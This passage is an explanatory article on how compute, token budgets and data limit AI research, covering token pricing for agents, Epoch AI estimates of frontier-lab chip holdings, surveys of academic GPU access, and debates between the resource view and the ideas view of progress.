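# Compute, tokens and data as limits on AI research: who can do it, and whether a resource lead lasts

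## What compute, tokens and data do in AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build, test and explain computer systems that learn to do tasks from examples. Since 2012 most of this research has centred on deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers on large amounts of data. In the 2020s the focus shifted to language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The research needs skilled people, computing power, data and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the work. A few companies have far more computing power than any university and can run far more AI systems.

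### The basic terms

Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI models. People measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications), hours of chip time, or money. One common unit, the petaflop/s-day, is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time.

Most AI compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games. Drawing an image and running a neural network both require many simple multiplications at once, and in the late 2000s researchers began using GPUs for AI. Google's Tensor Processing Units do the same job. Most large owners have a mixture of chips, so analysts often express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

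A model is a file of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text. A program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats billions or trillions of times. The final training run produces the model a company releases. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments, generating data, unreleased models and final training runs. Inference means running a finished model to get output, such as when someone asks Claude to fix a broken spreadsheet formula.

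Language models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word essay is about 2,000 tokens. Usage is also priced by the token. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens (what the model reads), cached input tokens (input stored from an earlier step so the model need not process it again) and output tokens (what the model writes). A token budget is the amount of model reading and writing that a researcher or group can pay for in a given time, such as 100 million tokens a week.

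An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's top generally available model can work for days on a loosely defined engineering problem and direct hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

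Frontier labs are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic doesn't release its models' parameters, so outsiders can only buy access. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and, with the right hardware, run. For example, a university group can retrain one of Meta's Llama models on its own chips without asking permission.

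A scaling law is an empirical relationship between a model's error and its size, training data and training compute. Researchers find one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. One such fit implies that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also double its training tokens. Scaling laws let people estimate how good a large model will be before they pay to train it.

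### Where the resources enter

Economists who study science often treat research as production. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses a simple model of this kind, in which a university's or company's output of papers depends on five inputs: knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. More of any one input yields more output if the others stay the same. An organisation need not own an input to use it. For example, a university can use a company's machines by collaborating with it. In AI, compute is the main equipment and datasets are the main materials.

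AI researchers need compute first of all to run experiments. Most claims in the field are about what happens when someone trains a model a certain way, and researchers usually check them by training one.

AI agents use tokens to do some of the research work itself, such as reading papers, writing code, launching runs and drafting text. In 2020, only people supplied the skill and effort for this work. Whoever runs an agent pays by the token. Tokens are also a form of compute, since GPUs perform the inference, but it helps to count them separately. A researcher who buys tokens pays the seller's price and works under the seller's rules, while a frontier lab runs its own models on its own chips.

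Some data is free, including much public web text. Companies hold other data that they collected from their users, an advantage that Ahmed and Wahed attribute to firms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. Groups can also pay experts to write examples, or have a model generate them. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in effect uses a token budget to produce a dataset.

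The production model does not specify how well one input can substitute for another, for instance whether a group short of GPUs can compensate with cleverer people or more agents. Much of the disagreement about unequal resources is about how far such substitution is possible.

### One question, from idea to paper

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a modified optimizer trains a language model better. The optimizer is the rule for how far and in which direction to move each parameter after each batch of text. Adam, a standard choice, keeps running averages of past corrections, and settings called betas control how far back those averages reach. A better optimizer would be a form of algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability with less compute.

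The work starts with reading, to find out whether someone has already tried the idea, and coding, to fit it into existing training software. This stage needs almost no GPU time. It takes a person days, while an agent probably uses a few million tokens.

Next the researcher picks the text and holds some out of training to measure error on later. Data is easy to get here, because public text will do and both optimizers must train on the same text. But to find out whether a training method improves medical advice, the group might need patient records or hundreds of hours of doctors' judgments.

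The comparison itself needs GPUs, and a fair one takes far more than two runs because each optimizer has settings that need tuning. Suppose the researcher tries five learning rates (the size of each parameter step) and four strengths of weight decay (a pull that keeps parameters small), and repeats every combination from three random starting points. That makes 60 runs per optimizer and 120 in all. If a run on the smallest model uses one unit of compute, the total so far is 120 units.

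Skimping on the old optimizer would spoil the result, since a neglected baseline makes any newcomer look good. Even experts leave baselines badly tuned. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, described a case on a podcast in March 2026, No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*. He had tuned a small training project by hand, with two decades of experience behind him, and thought it was in good shape. Then he left an agent to work on it overnight. As he told No Priors, it found that he had forgotten the weight decay on one group of parameters and that his Adam betas were not well tuned. The settings also interact, so changing one can move the best value of another. (The same kind of setup, as Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported, got through 700 experiments in two days.)

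A gain on a tiny model is only weak evidence, so the researcher next tests larger ones. Suppose there are three, each needing four times the compute of the one before: 4, 16 and 64 units a run. The researcher uses only the best settings from the small model, so two optimizers and three starting points make six runs at each size. That adds 6 × (4 + 16 + 64) = 504 units, bringing the total to 624. The six runs at the largest size, out of 138 in all, use 384 units, or about 62% of the total. One more step up in size would take another 1,536 units and more than triple the total.

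A group's compute budget limits how large a model it can test before it has to extrapolate. A group with few GPUs stops at some size, fits a curve through its results and argues that the trend will continue. A frontier lab can check that trend at larger sizes, but it eventually extrapolates too. Karpathy described frontier labs' method as a great deal of exploration on small models followed by extrapolation to large ones.

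The last steps are the evaluation runs, which are inference and need fairly little compute here, and the writing, which takes tokens and human judgment. So the optimizer paper needs a lot of GPU time, little data, and a moderate number of tokens, or more if agents also run the search for settings. A paper that tests existing chatbots for some flaw might need no training, with nearly its whole budget going to tokens.

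### From "compute divide" to "token divide"

The terms for this inequality have changed with the scarce resource since at least 2020. Ahmed and Wahed coined "compute divide" for the uneven access to computing power between large technology firms and non-elite universities. Their account begins in 2012, when a team won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a model trained on GPUs. They argue that before then, most researchers used the same general-purpose hardware and competed on their ideas. Afterwards, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months instead of about every two years, and researchers without special hardware fell behind.

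Their evidence covers 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, but it is indirect about compute because they had no count of anyone's GPUs. They compared the words in the papers, found that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did, and inferred that access to compute explained part of the gap. That is a reasonable inference, but talent and private data moved to the companies in the same years and may also explain part of it.

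In August 2023, *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, divided the field into the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor". The podcast Latent Space credits the article with coining the terms. The GPU-rich were a handful of firms with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, where a single researcher could get hundreds or thousands of GPUs for a side project. The GPU-poor included startups and open-source developers, but also well-known companies such as Hugging Face and Databricks. The distinction depended on the number of chips per researcher and how that number compared with the firm's ambitions. Patel and Nishball thought the GPU-poor were wasting their time on things like adapting models on chips with too little memory.

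By 2026, discussion had shifted to tokens. In the *No Priors* interview, the host, Sarah Guo, asked Karpathy what limited his work. He said that unused subscription quota now made him uneasy, as idle GPUs had when he was a PhD student. According to an unofficial transcript, he said, "But now it's not about FLOPs, it's about tokens." (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the usual count of raw compute.) He then said the question was "what token throughput do you command?"

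Karpathy was talking about how one person gets the most out of coding agents, and he didn't claim that training compute had stopped mattering. In the same conversation he pointed out that frontier labs have clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs for this kind of automated experiment. He and Guo agreed that someone with tokens to spare is limited mainly by their own skill at directing agents.

Other writers applied the idea to the general public. In April, Asia Times (2026) wrote about "token inequality" and contrasted AI with email and broadband, which began as privileges but spread to nearly everyone. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that falling prices alone will not close the divide. In August, Kevin Frazier used the term "tokenocracy" in Tech Policy Press and asked Congress to fund a minimum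 of token access for every American. The older terms were about who can build models or do research on them, while these are mostly about who can use them. The newer terms also apply to researchers, who now use models to do research.

### What a token budget costs

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) dates these rates to 9 November 2026. The previous version cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2 but costs $0.40 per million cached tokens, according to the price tracker ModelIndex.ai in *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

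The cached rate matters because at every step an agent's model gets the whole conversation so far, including files, commands and error messages, plus whatever is new, so most of the tokens are old text. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a paper on automated research, found that cache reads made up most of the raw token count in its runs. In May it put their price at about a tenth of the price of fresh input. At current rates, the fraction is one fortieth for Fable 5.2 and one twentieth for Astra.

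*One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* is a log by the developer rulestack of a single prompt that kept a group of agents busy for 23 hours. Of the 3.57 billion tokens, 22 long-lived agents used 2.34 billion. If all 22 worked the whole time, each used about 4.6 million tokens an hour, which I will round to 5 million.

The mix of cached, fresh input and output tokens is also unknown. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) priced ten days of one developer's agent transcripts at list rates. Cache reads, at $1.00 per million tokens, made up 67% of the total for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. An hourly mix of 4.87 million cached tokens, 100,000 fresh input tokens and 30,000 output tokens gives nearly that share at Fable 5's prices. The same hour costs $2.97 at Fable 5.2's prices, with $0.97 for cached text, $0.80 for fresh input and $1.20 for output. It costs $3.95 with Astra.

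| Agents running | Tokens per month | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, office hours (176 hours) | 0.9 billion | $520 | $690 |
| 1, day and night (720 hours) | 3.6 billion | $2,100 | $2,800 |
| 10, day and night | 36 billion | $21,000 | $28,000 |
| 100, day and night | 360 billion | $210,000 | $280,000 |

These estimates are rough. They leave out the separate charge for writing text to the cache, and they depend heavily on caching. Without it, the ten Fable agents would cost about $295,000 a month. Token use is also hard to forecast. In the coding tasks of *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents' advance predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. The cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model needs. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models do better on demanding tasks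 with fewer output tokens, which would lower that cost even if the price per token stayed the same.

The table also excludes GPU time for experiments. Ten agents could spend $21,000 on the optimizer question, but they would have no trained model unless someone also paid for the 624 units of compute.

Many researchers never see a bill like this, because their budget comes as a quota or a gift. The Shanghai news site 上观新闻, in *大学发Token，算力成为新的“隐形图书馆”* (2026), reported that the University of Science and Technology of China gives each person 100 million tokens a day, and that Tongji University gives 100 million a week. Either quota is ample for coursework. A lecturer in the same article estimated that a student's data-analysis exercise takes about 600,000 tokens and costs less than one yuan on a Chinese model. But an agent that uses 5 million tokens an hour would exhaust either quota in 20 hours.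 As an example of a gift, Broadband Breakfast, in *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, quotes Frazier's account of a 91-page report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, which relied on $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. That would pay for roughly 100,000 agent-hours of Astra at the rate above.

"Token-rich" and "token-starved" are loose labels with no agreed threshold. Here, token-rich means able to run the best models on research about as much as is useful, and token-starved means held back from doing so by price, quota or permission. The student and the agent can have the same quota, yet one can be token-rich and the other token-starved. Permission is a limit in biology and cybersecurity, for example, where Fable 5.2 automatically passes many queries to less capable models and researchers have to apply for fuller access. A practical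 test is whether a researcher would use the best models much more if they were free and unrestricted.

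## How unequal the resources are

No frontier lab publishes a count of its chips, so outsiders infer it from what the companies disclose, mainly electric power and spending. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this in September 2026 for the five American developers it believes have the most compute. The table shows estimates for the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and for the end of 2024, mostly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

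| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

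Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division, and SpaceXAI is the company formerly called xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The figures cover all of these developers' compute use, including answering customers' queries, on both rented and owned chips. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first.

OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. The median estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) put the world's working total at roughly 16 million at the end of 2025, which would give the five labs a bit under 40% of it. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and uses such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

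### How Epoch AI got these numbers

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, to allow for installation. It then estimates the number of chips from the power each type draws, which is roughly known. Finally, it converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100.

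Several of these inputs are uncertain. For example, there is a small chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, in which case it would power fewer chips. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the result. The headline figure is the median result, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million instead of 1.74 million.

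The other estimates rely more on judgment. Anthropic's starts from a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's reported 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but it hasn't resolved the discrepancy. The DeepMind estimate depends on how much of Google's compute the lab gets, which is hard to determine. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, that 69% of them were operating, and that DeepMind used 46% of those. Epoch AI says the last percentage involves significant guesswork, and the Meta estimate has the same weakness.

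SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because SpaceX has disclosed a lot about its two large sites near Memphis. Even so, Epoch AI's methodology page gives a median of 635,000 for the same date, not 615,000, though differences of that size don't matter for a comparison with universities.

### Where the research money goes

Only part of a lab's compute goes to research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products. The R&D half cost about $8 billion and amounts to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024 the R&D share was larger, at $5 billion out of $6.8 billion, or nearly three quarters. Epoch AI based those figures on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, and was also spreading the expense of research compute over several years at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year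 schedule and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. The reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, so the last months of that year are projections.

The final training runs of released models account for less than half of AI companies' R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

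| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The totals come from the companies or press reports, but the shares are estimates, because none of the three discloses what a given model cost to train. Denain and Wu mostly started from the number of operations each final run needed. They divided that by the operations a chip completes in an hour, which is its peak speed times the fraction of that speed achieved in training, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. For example, an imaginary run might need 10^24 operations on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second.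 At 25% of peak, one chip does about 9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run needs about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.2 million.

The fraction of peak speed could plausibly be from 15% to 35%, and the price from $1.50 to $3, so Denain and Wu ran a simulation over those ranges too. They also matched each company's spending to models released about a quarter later, since a company pays for a model months before releasing it.

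MiniMax's share is the least certain because it includes a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the $141 million still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research.

According to Denain and Wu, the other 77% to 90% of R&D compute spending went to experiments, generated data and unreleased models. The optimizer study described earlier would fall entirely in this category if a lab did it. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and time spent waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Denain and Wu also consider what the shares imply for companies trying to catch up, but three companies are too few to settle that.

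Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). This fits earlier press reports, cited by Epoch AI, of about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. The half-year total is more than Anthropic's whole reported cloud bill for 2025, but it includes infrastructure as well as compute, so it isn't comparable with the R&D figures in the table. Anthropic also plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). OpenAI's president has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three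 times its 2025 bill. The end-of-2025 estimates are therefore already low.

### What a university researcher has

The figures for universities come from a much smaller study, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed academic AI researchers for three weeks in April 2024. The questionnaire circulated by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students. The questions were about what one person or project could use, not what the whole department owned.

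A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-off respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The usual chips were Nvidia's RTX 3090, A6000 and A100, which sold for about $1,300, $4,800 and $19,000 each. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s. 85% had no cloud budget, partly because renting costs more than buying. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

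One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and longer near paper deadlines. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster couldn't run one job across several machines, which rules out training larger models.

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long several published models would take to train on such hardware. They timed short stretches of training, extrapolated to the full run, and searched for the fastest settings on each set of GPUs. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, would take 18 days on four A100s with the best settings they found and 41 days with default ones. Its original developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days, compared with 72 for the tuned version. That is encouraging for universities, but Pythia-6.9B, a model about seven times as large, would take 170 days on the same four A100s.

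The survey's sample is small and self-selected. Researchers frustrated with their GPUs may have been more likely to respond, which would make academia look poorer than it is. The survey is also two and a half years old, but writers still rely on it for the academic side of the comparison. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article for the Computing Community Consortium, which represents US computing researchers, cited its figures in November. Conditions have probably improved a little since the survey. The share of language-processing papers reporting only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

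### The gap, worked two ways

Comparing a lab's computing power with a university group's requires a common unit, here the H100. Four A100s have a combined peak speed of about 1.25 H100s. They performed closer to 1.8 H100s in the Pythia-1B timings, but 1.25 is the consistent choice because the lab estimates also use peak speeds.

OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, about 1.4 million times what the typical survey respondent could use for a project. The half that went to R&D was about 720,000 times the respondent's amount. But the survey took place in April 2024. OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents a few months before the survey and 386,000 at the end of that year, so the ratio for total compute at the time was somewhere between 80,000 and 310,000.

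These large ratios compare a whole company with one person's project. Dividing the lab's R&D compute by the number of people who share it gives a better measure of what an individual can do. The headcounts in the next table are assumptions that cover a wide range. The academic in the last column is assumed to have four A100s all year, which is generous.

| Assumed number of people sharing OpenAI's R&D compute | H100-equivalents per person | Multiple of one academic with four A100s |
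|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 600 | 480 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 240 |
| 6,000 | 150 | 120 |

If the academic has the GPUs only a quarter of the time, which may be closer to the survey's "days at a time", each multiple is four times larger, and the middle case is about 960.

The gap in spending per person is similar. OpenAI spent $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, or about $2.7 million for each of 3,000 people. A university machine with four A100s cost about $85,000, or $17,000 a year over five years, so the ratio is about 160. This is somewhat lower than the ratio of 240 based on chips because OpenAI rents newer chips that do more per dollar, even after the cloud provider's margin. The university figure leaves out electricity and staff.

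A lab's average compute per person does not show how much any one employee can use. Some R&D compute spending goes to final training runs, which took about 10% of that spending in 2024, and some goes to unreleased models and data generation that serve the whole company. Mark Zuckerberg has promised Meta's lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but Epoch AI could not base an estimate on that claim because he did not say which compute he meant or whom he counted as a researcher.

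Still, a factor of a few hundred is a reasonable guess. The optimizer study increased compute in fourfold steps, so a researcher with 240 times the budget could test models about four steps further up, at around 250 times the compute per run. That advantage is large if the answer depends on model size and much smaller otherwise.

### Gaps among universities

Universities also differ greatly in research spending. The Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey collects this figure from computing departments that grant PhDs. According to Allen and Taufer, in the 2025 survey the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed nearly flat. The comparison covers only 57 US departments, so the 90th percentile is close to the sixth-largest budget, and a few big grants could change it a lot. The figures aren't adjusted for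 inflation.

A department at the 90th percentile spent less than a third as much on all its research, including salaries, as MiniMax spent on R&D compute alone. MiniMax is a small developer by industry standards.

Spending on computing research also varies by location. Allen and Taufer looked at 146 US universities in the top research category, using federal data for 2024. Those in states that qualify for EPSCoR, a National Science Foundation programme for states that have received little research funding, spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere.

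In Germany, 55 of 64 universities have their own computing cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences do, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Ten of the clusters are open only to particular research groups. Public programmes that share computing power between institutions can narrow some of these gaps.

### What researchers say holds them back

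Compute is not necessarily what researchers lack most, since the measures above only cover what they have. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed US researchers, and more respondents pointed to talent and data than to compute.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran the survey from late spring to July 2022. It compiled a list of about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences while at US institutions, and about 3,900 people in technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

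When asked about their most significant project of the past five years, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. Respondents also reported rejecting and abandoning projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

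Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. This does not establish that they had similar computing power, because an hour on an old desktop GPU counts the same as an hour on the newest data-centre chip, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. They preferred GPU-hours to cost partly because more respondents could report them, and because many academics use university machines that someone else has already paid for. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

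The survey is also old for this question, since it closed four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and long before researchers could give days of work to AI agents. Its industry respondents came from many kinds of company, so it provides little evidence about frontier labs.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to, because for many academics in both, a shortage of compute seems to have made projects smaller without stopping them. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 66% of respondents rated their access to GPUs at three out of five or lower, but a three meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to". In the Gelles survey, 76% had revised a project at least sometimes in the past two years because they lacked compute, but 43% had never rejected a project for that reason.

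People who already used a lot of compute were the most worried about having enough in future, especially the academics among them. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers who like compute-heavy questions take them up and then run short, while others choose work that their machines can handle. One respondent described deliberately choosing such work, adding that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". If many researchers do this, a survey about their current projects will understate how much compute limits the field, because it leaves out the projects that nobody proposed.

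## Three views of what limits AI research

People who accept these figures still disagree about what they mean. On the resource view, the groups with the most compute will make most of the discoveries, whoever works there. On the ideas view, good ideas are scarcer than chips, and testing one takes far less compute than the largest labs own. On the catch-up view, the labs are ahead, but their lead should shrink as methods spread and prices fall. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and several of the researchers below supply arguments for two.

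### The resource view

The resource view usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use increasing computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin".

He gives four cases. Most computer chess researchers tried to encode what good players understand about the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching deeply through possible moves. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, except that the winning systems also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models that did a lot of computation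 beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, which the field later discarded for deep learning.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. Doing so helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, partly because the added knowledge makes the method too complicated to benefit from more computation. He thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep improving however much computation there is.

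Many researchers found this out for themselves. In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie recalls spending months at Oxford designing computer vision networks by hand. In early 2021, a simple system trained with vastly more compute outperformed all of them. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and came away convinced of the importance of compute.

However, Sutton's essay is about change over time. It does not discuss rich and poor groups, and the falling cost of computation that drives his argument helps everyone. Concluding that resources decide who makes the discoveries requires at least two more premises.

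One view is that whoever has the most compute gains the most from any new method, no matter who invented it. Suppose a university group finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. If the method also works at large scale, a frontier lab can adopt it and use the same amount of compute as before to train a model that would previously have needed ten times as much. Although the university group gets credit for the paper, the lab ends up with the best model and can run the follow-up experiments sooner.

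The other premise is that money now buys some of the thinking too. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argued this in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, after giving groups of AI agents a topic in theoretical science but no scientific ideas and getting back more results than they could check. For a given model, they write, a larger budget buys more results and solves harder problems. So two equally able researchers with unequal budgets will produce unequal bodies of work, and hiring committees will credit the difference to the researchers, in effect rewarding the budget. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect falling prices to soften this over time, though a larger budget will still buy more at any one moment. They do not welcome the trend, and would like universities to decide openly whether to provide computation as a shared resource, like libraries.

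If they are right, it is also hard to tell good judgement from a large budget. A lab's researchers may look unusually insightful because they can test 50 hunches and publish only the three that worked.

The historical evidence for the resource view is weaker than it looks, because Sutton picked cases in which a compute-heavy method won and did not count the compute-heavy methods that failed. Most methods do not keep improving as researchers add compute. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists several conditions for this to happen. The data must contain a steady supply of rarer and harder patterns for a larger model to learn. The architecture must be able to represent those patterns, stay numerically stable, and pass a useful training signal to most of its parameters. The optimizer must keep reducing the error as the model grows. Older optimizers often failed to do this, and language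 models became scalable only once researchers had Adam. Researchers needed new ideas to meet each of these conditions. Sutton allows for this in his account of speech recognition, where the extra computation helped once researchers had also found a way to use it.

The winning methods still used some human knowledge. Sutton says that modern vision networks keep only convolution and a few invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a network that learns to spot a cat in one corner can spot it in another. People built in the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He described the choice as one between putting large amounts of compute into learning networks and designing a structure for a specialised kind of computation, but a convolutional network does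 both.

So the history supports the modest claim that researchers should prefer methods that improve with more compute. It doesn't show whether the people who find those methods need the most compute themselves.

### The ideas view

Ilya Sutskever is better placed than most people to argue that resources aren't the main limit on AI research. He was one of the three people behind AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and he co-founded OpenAI and worked on GPT-3, the model that persuaded much of the industry to scale up. He now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

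Sutskever says that from roughly 2012 to 2020 researchers tried many different things, and from roughly 2020 to 2025 they mostly scaled one recipe, pre-training, which means training a large network to predict text. Companies liked the recipe because they knew that adding compute and data in the right proportions would produce a better model, whereas paying researchers to come up with something new might produce nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the results. He therefore expects a return to research, "just with big computers."

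He sees several possible bottlenecks in research, including having ideas and being able to try them out, which takes compute and engineering. In the 1990s, he says, some people had good ideas but could only demonstrate them at a scale too small to convince anyone, so compute was the bottleneck. Compute has since grown so much that it often no longer is. Meanwhile, scaling led everyone to do the same thing, so there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

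His evidence is the amount of compute behind some famous advances. AlexNet used two GPUs. The experiments that produced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, used between 8 and 64 GPUs in 2017. He estimates that 64 of those GPUs are worth about two of today's. By that conversion, the typical academic in the survey described above, with four A100s, has nearly enough compute to repeat the transformer experiments.

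Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous straight away, and that people adopted it because it kept working at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the compute that other labs have. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion and that its rivals spend part of their larger budgets on inference and product staff, so the gap in research money is smaller than it appears. This reply is not very convincing, because OpenAI's $8 billion of R&D compute in 2025 already excludes inference and is more than twice what SSI had raised in total. He was more convincing when he said that the large labs split their research compute among many projects, and that a company trying something different doesn't need the maximum scale to show that it works.

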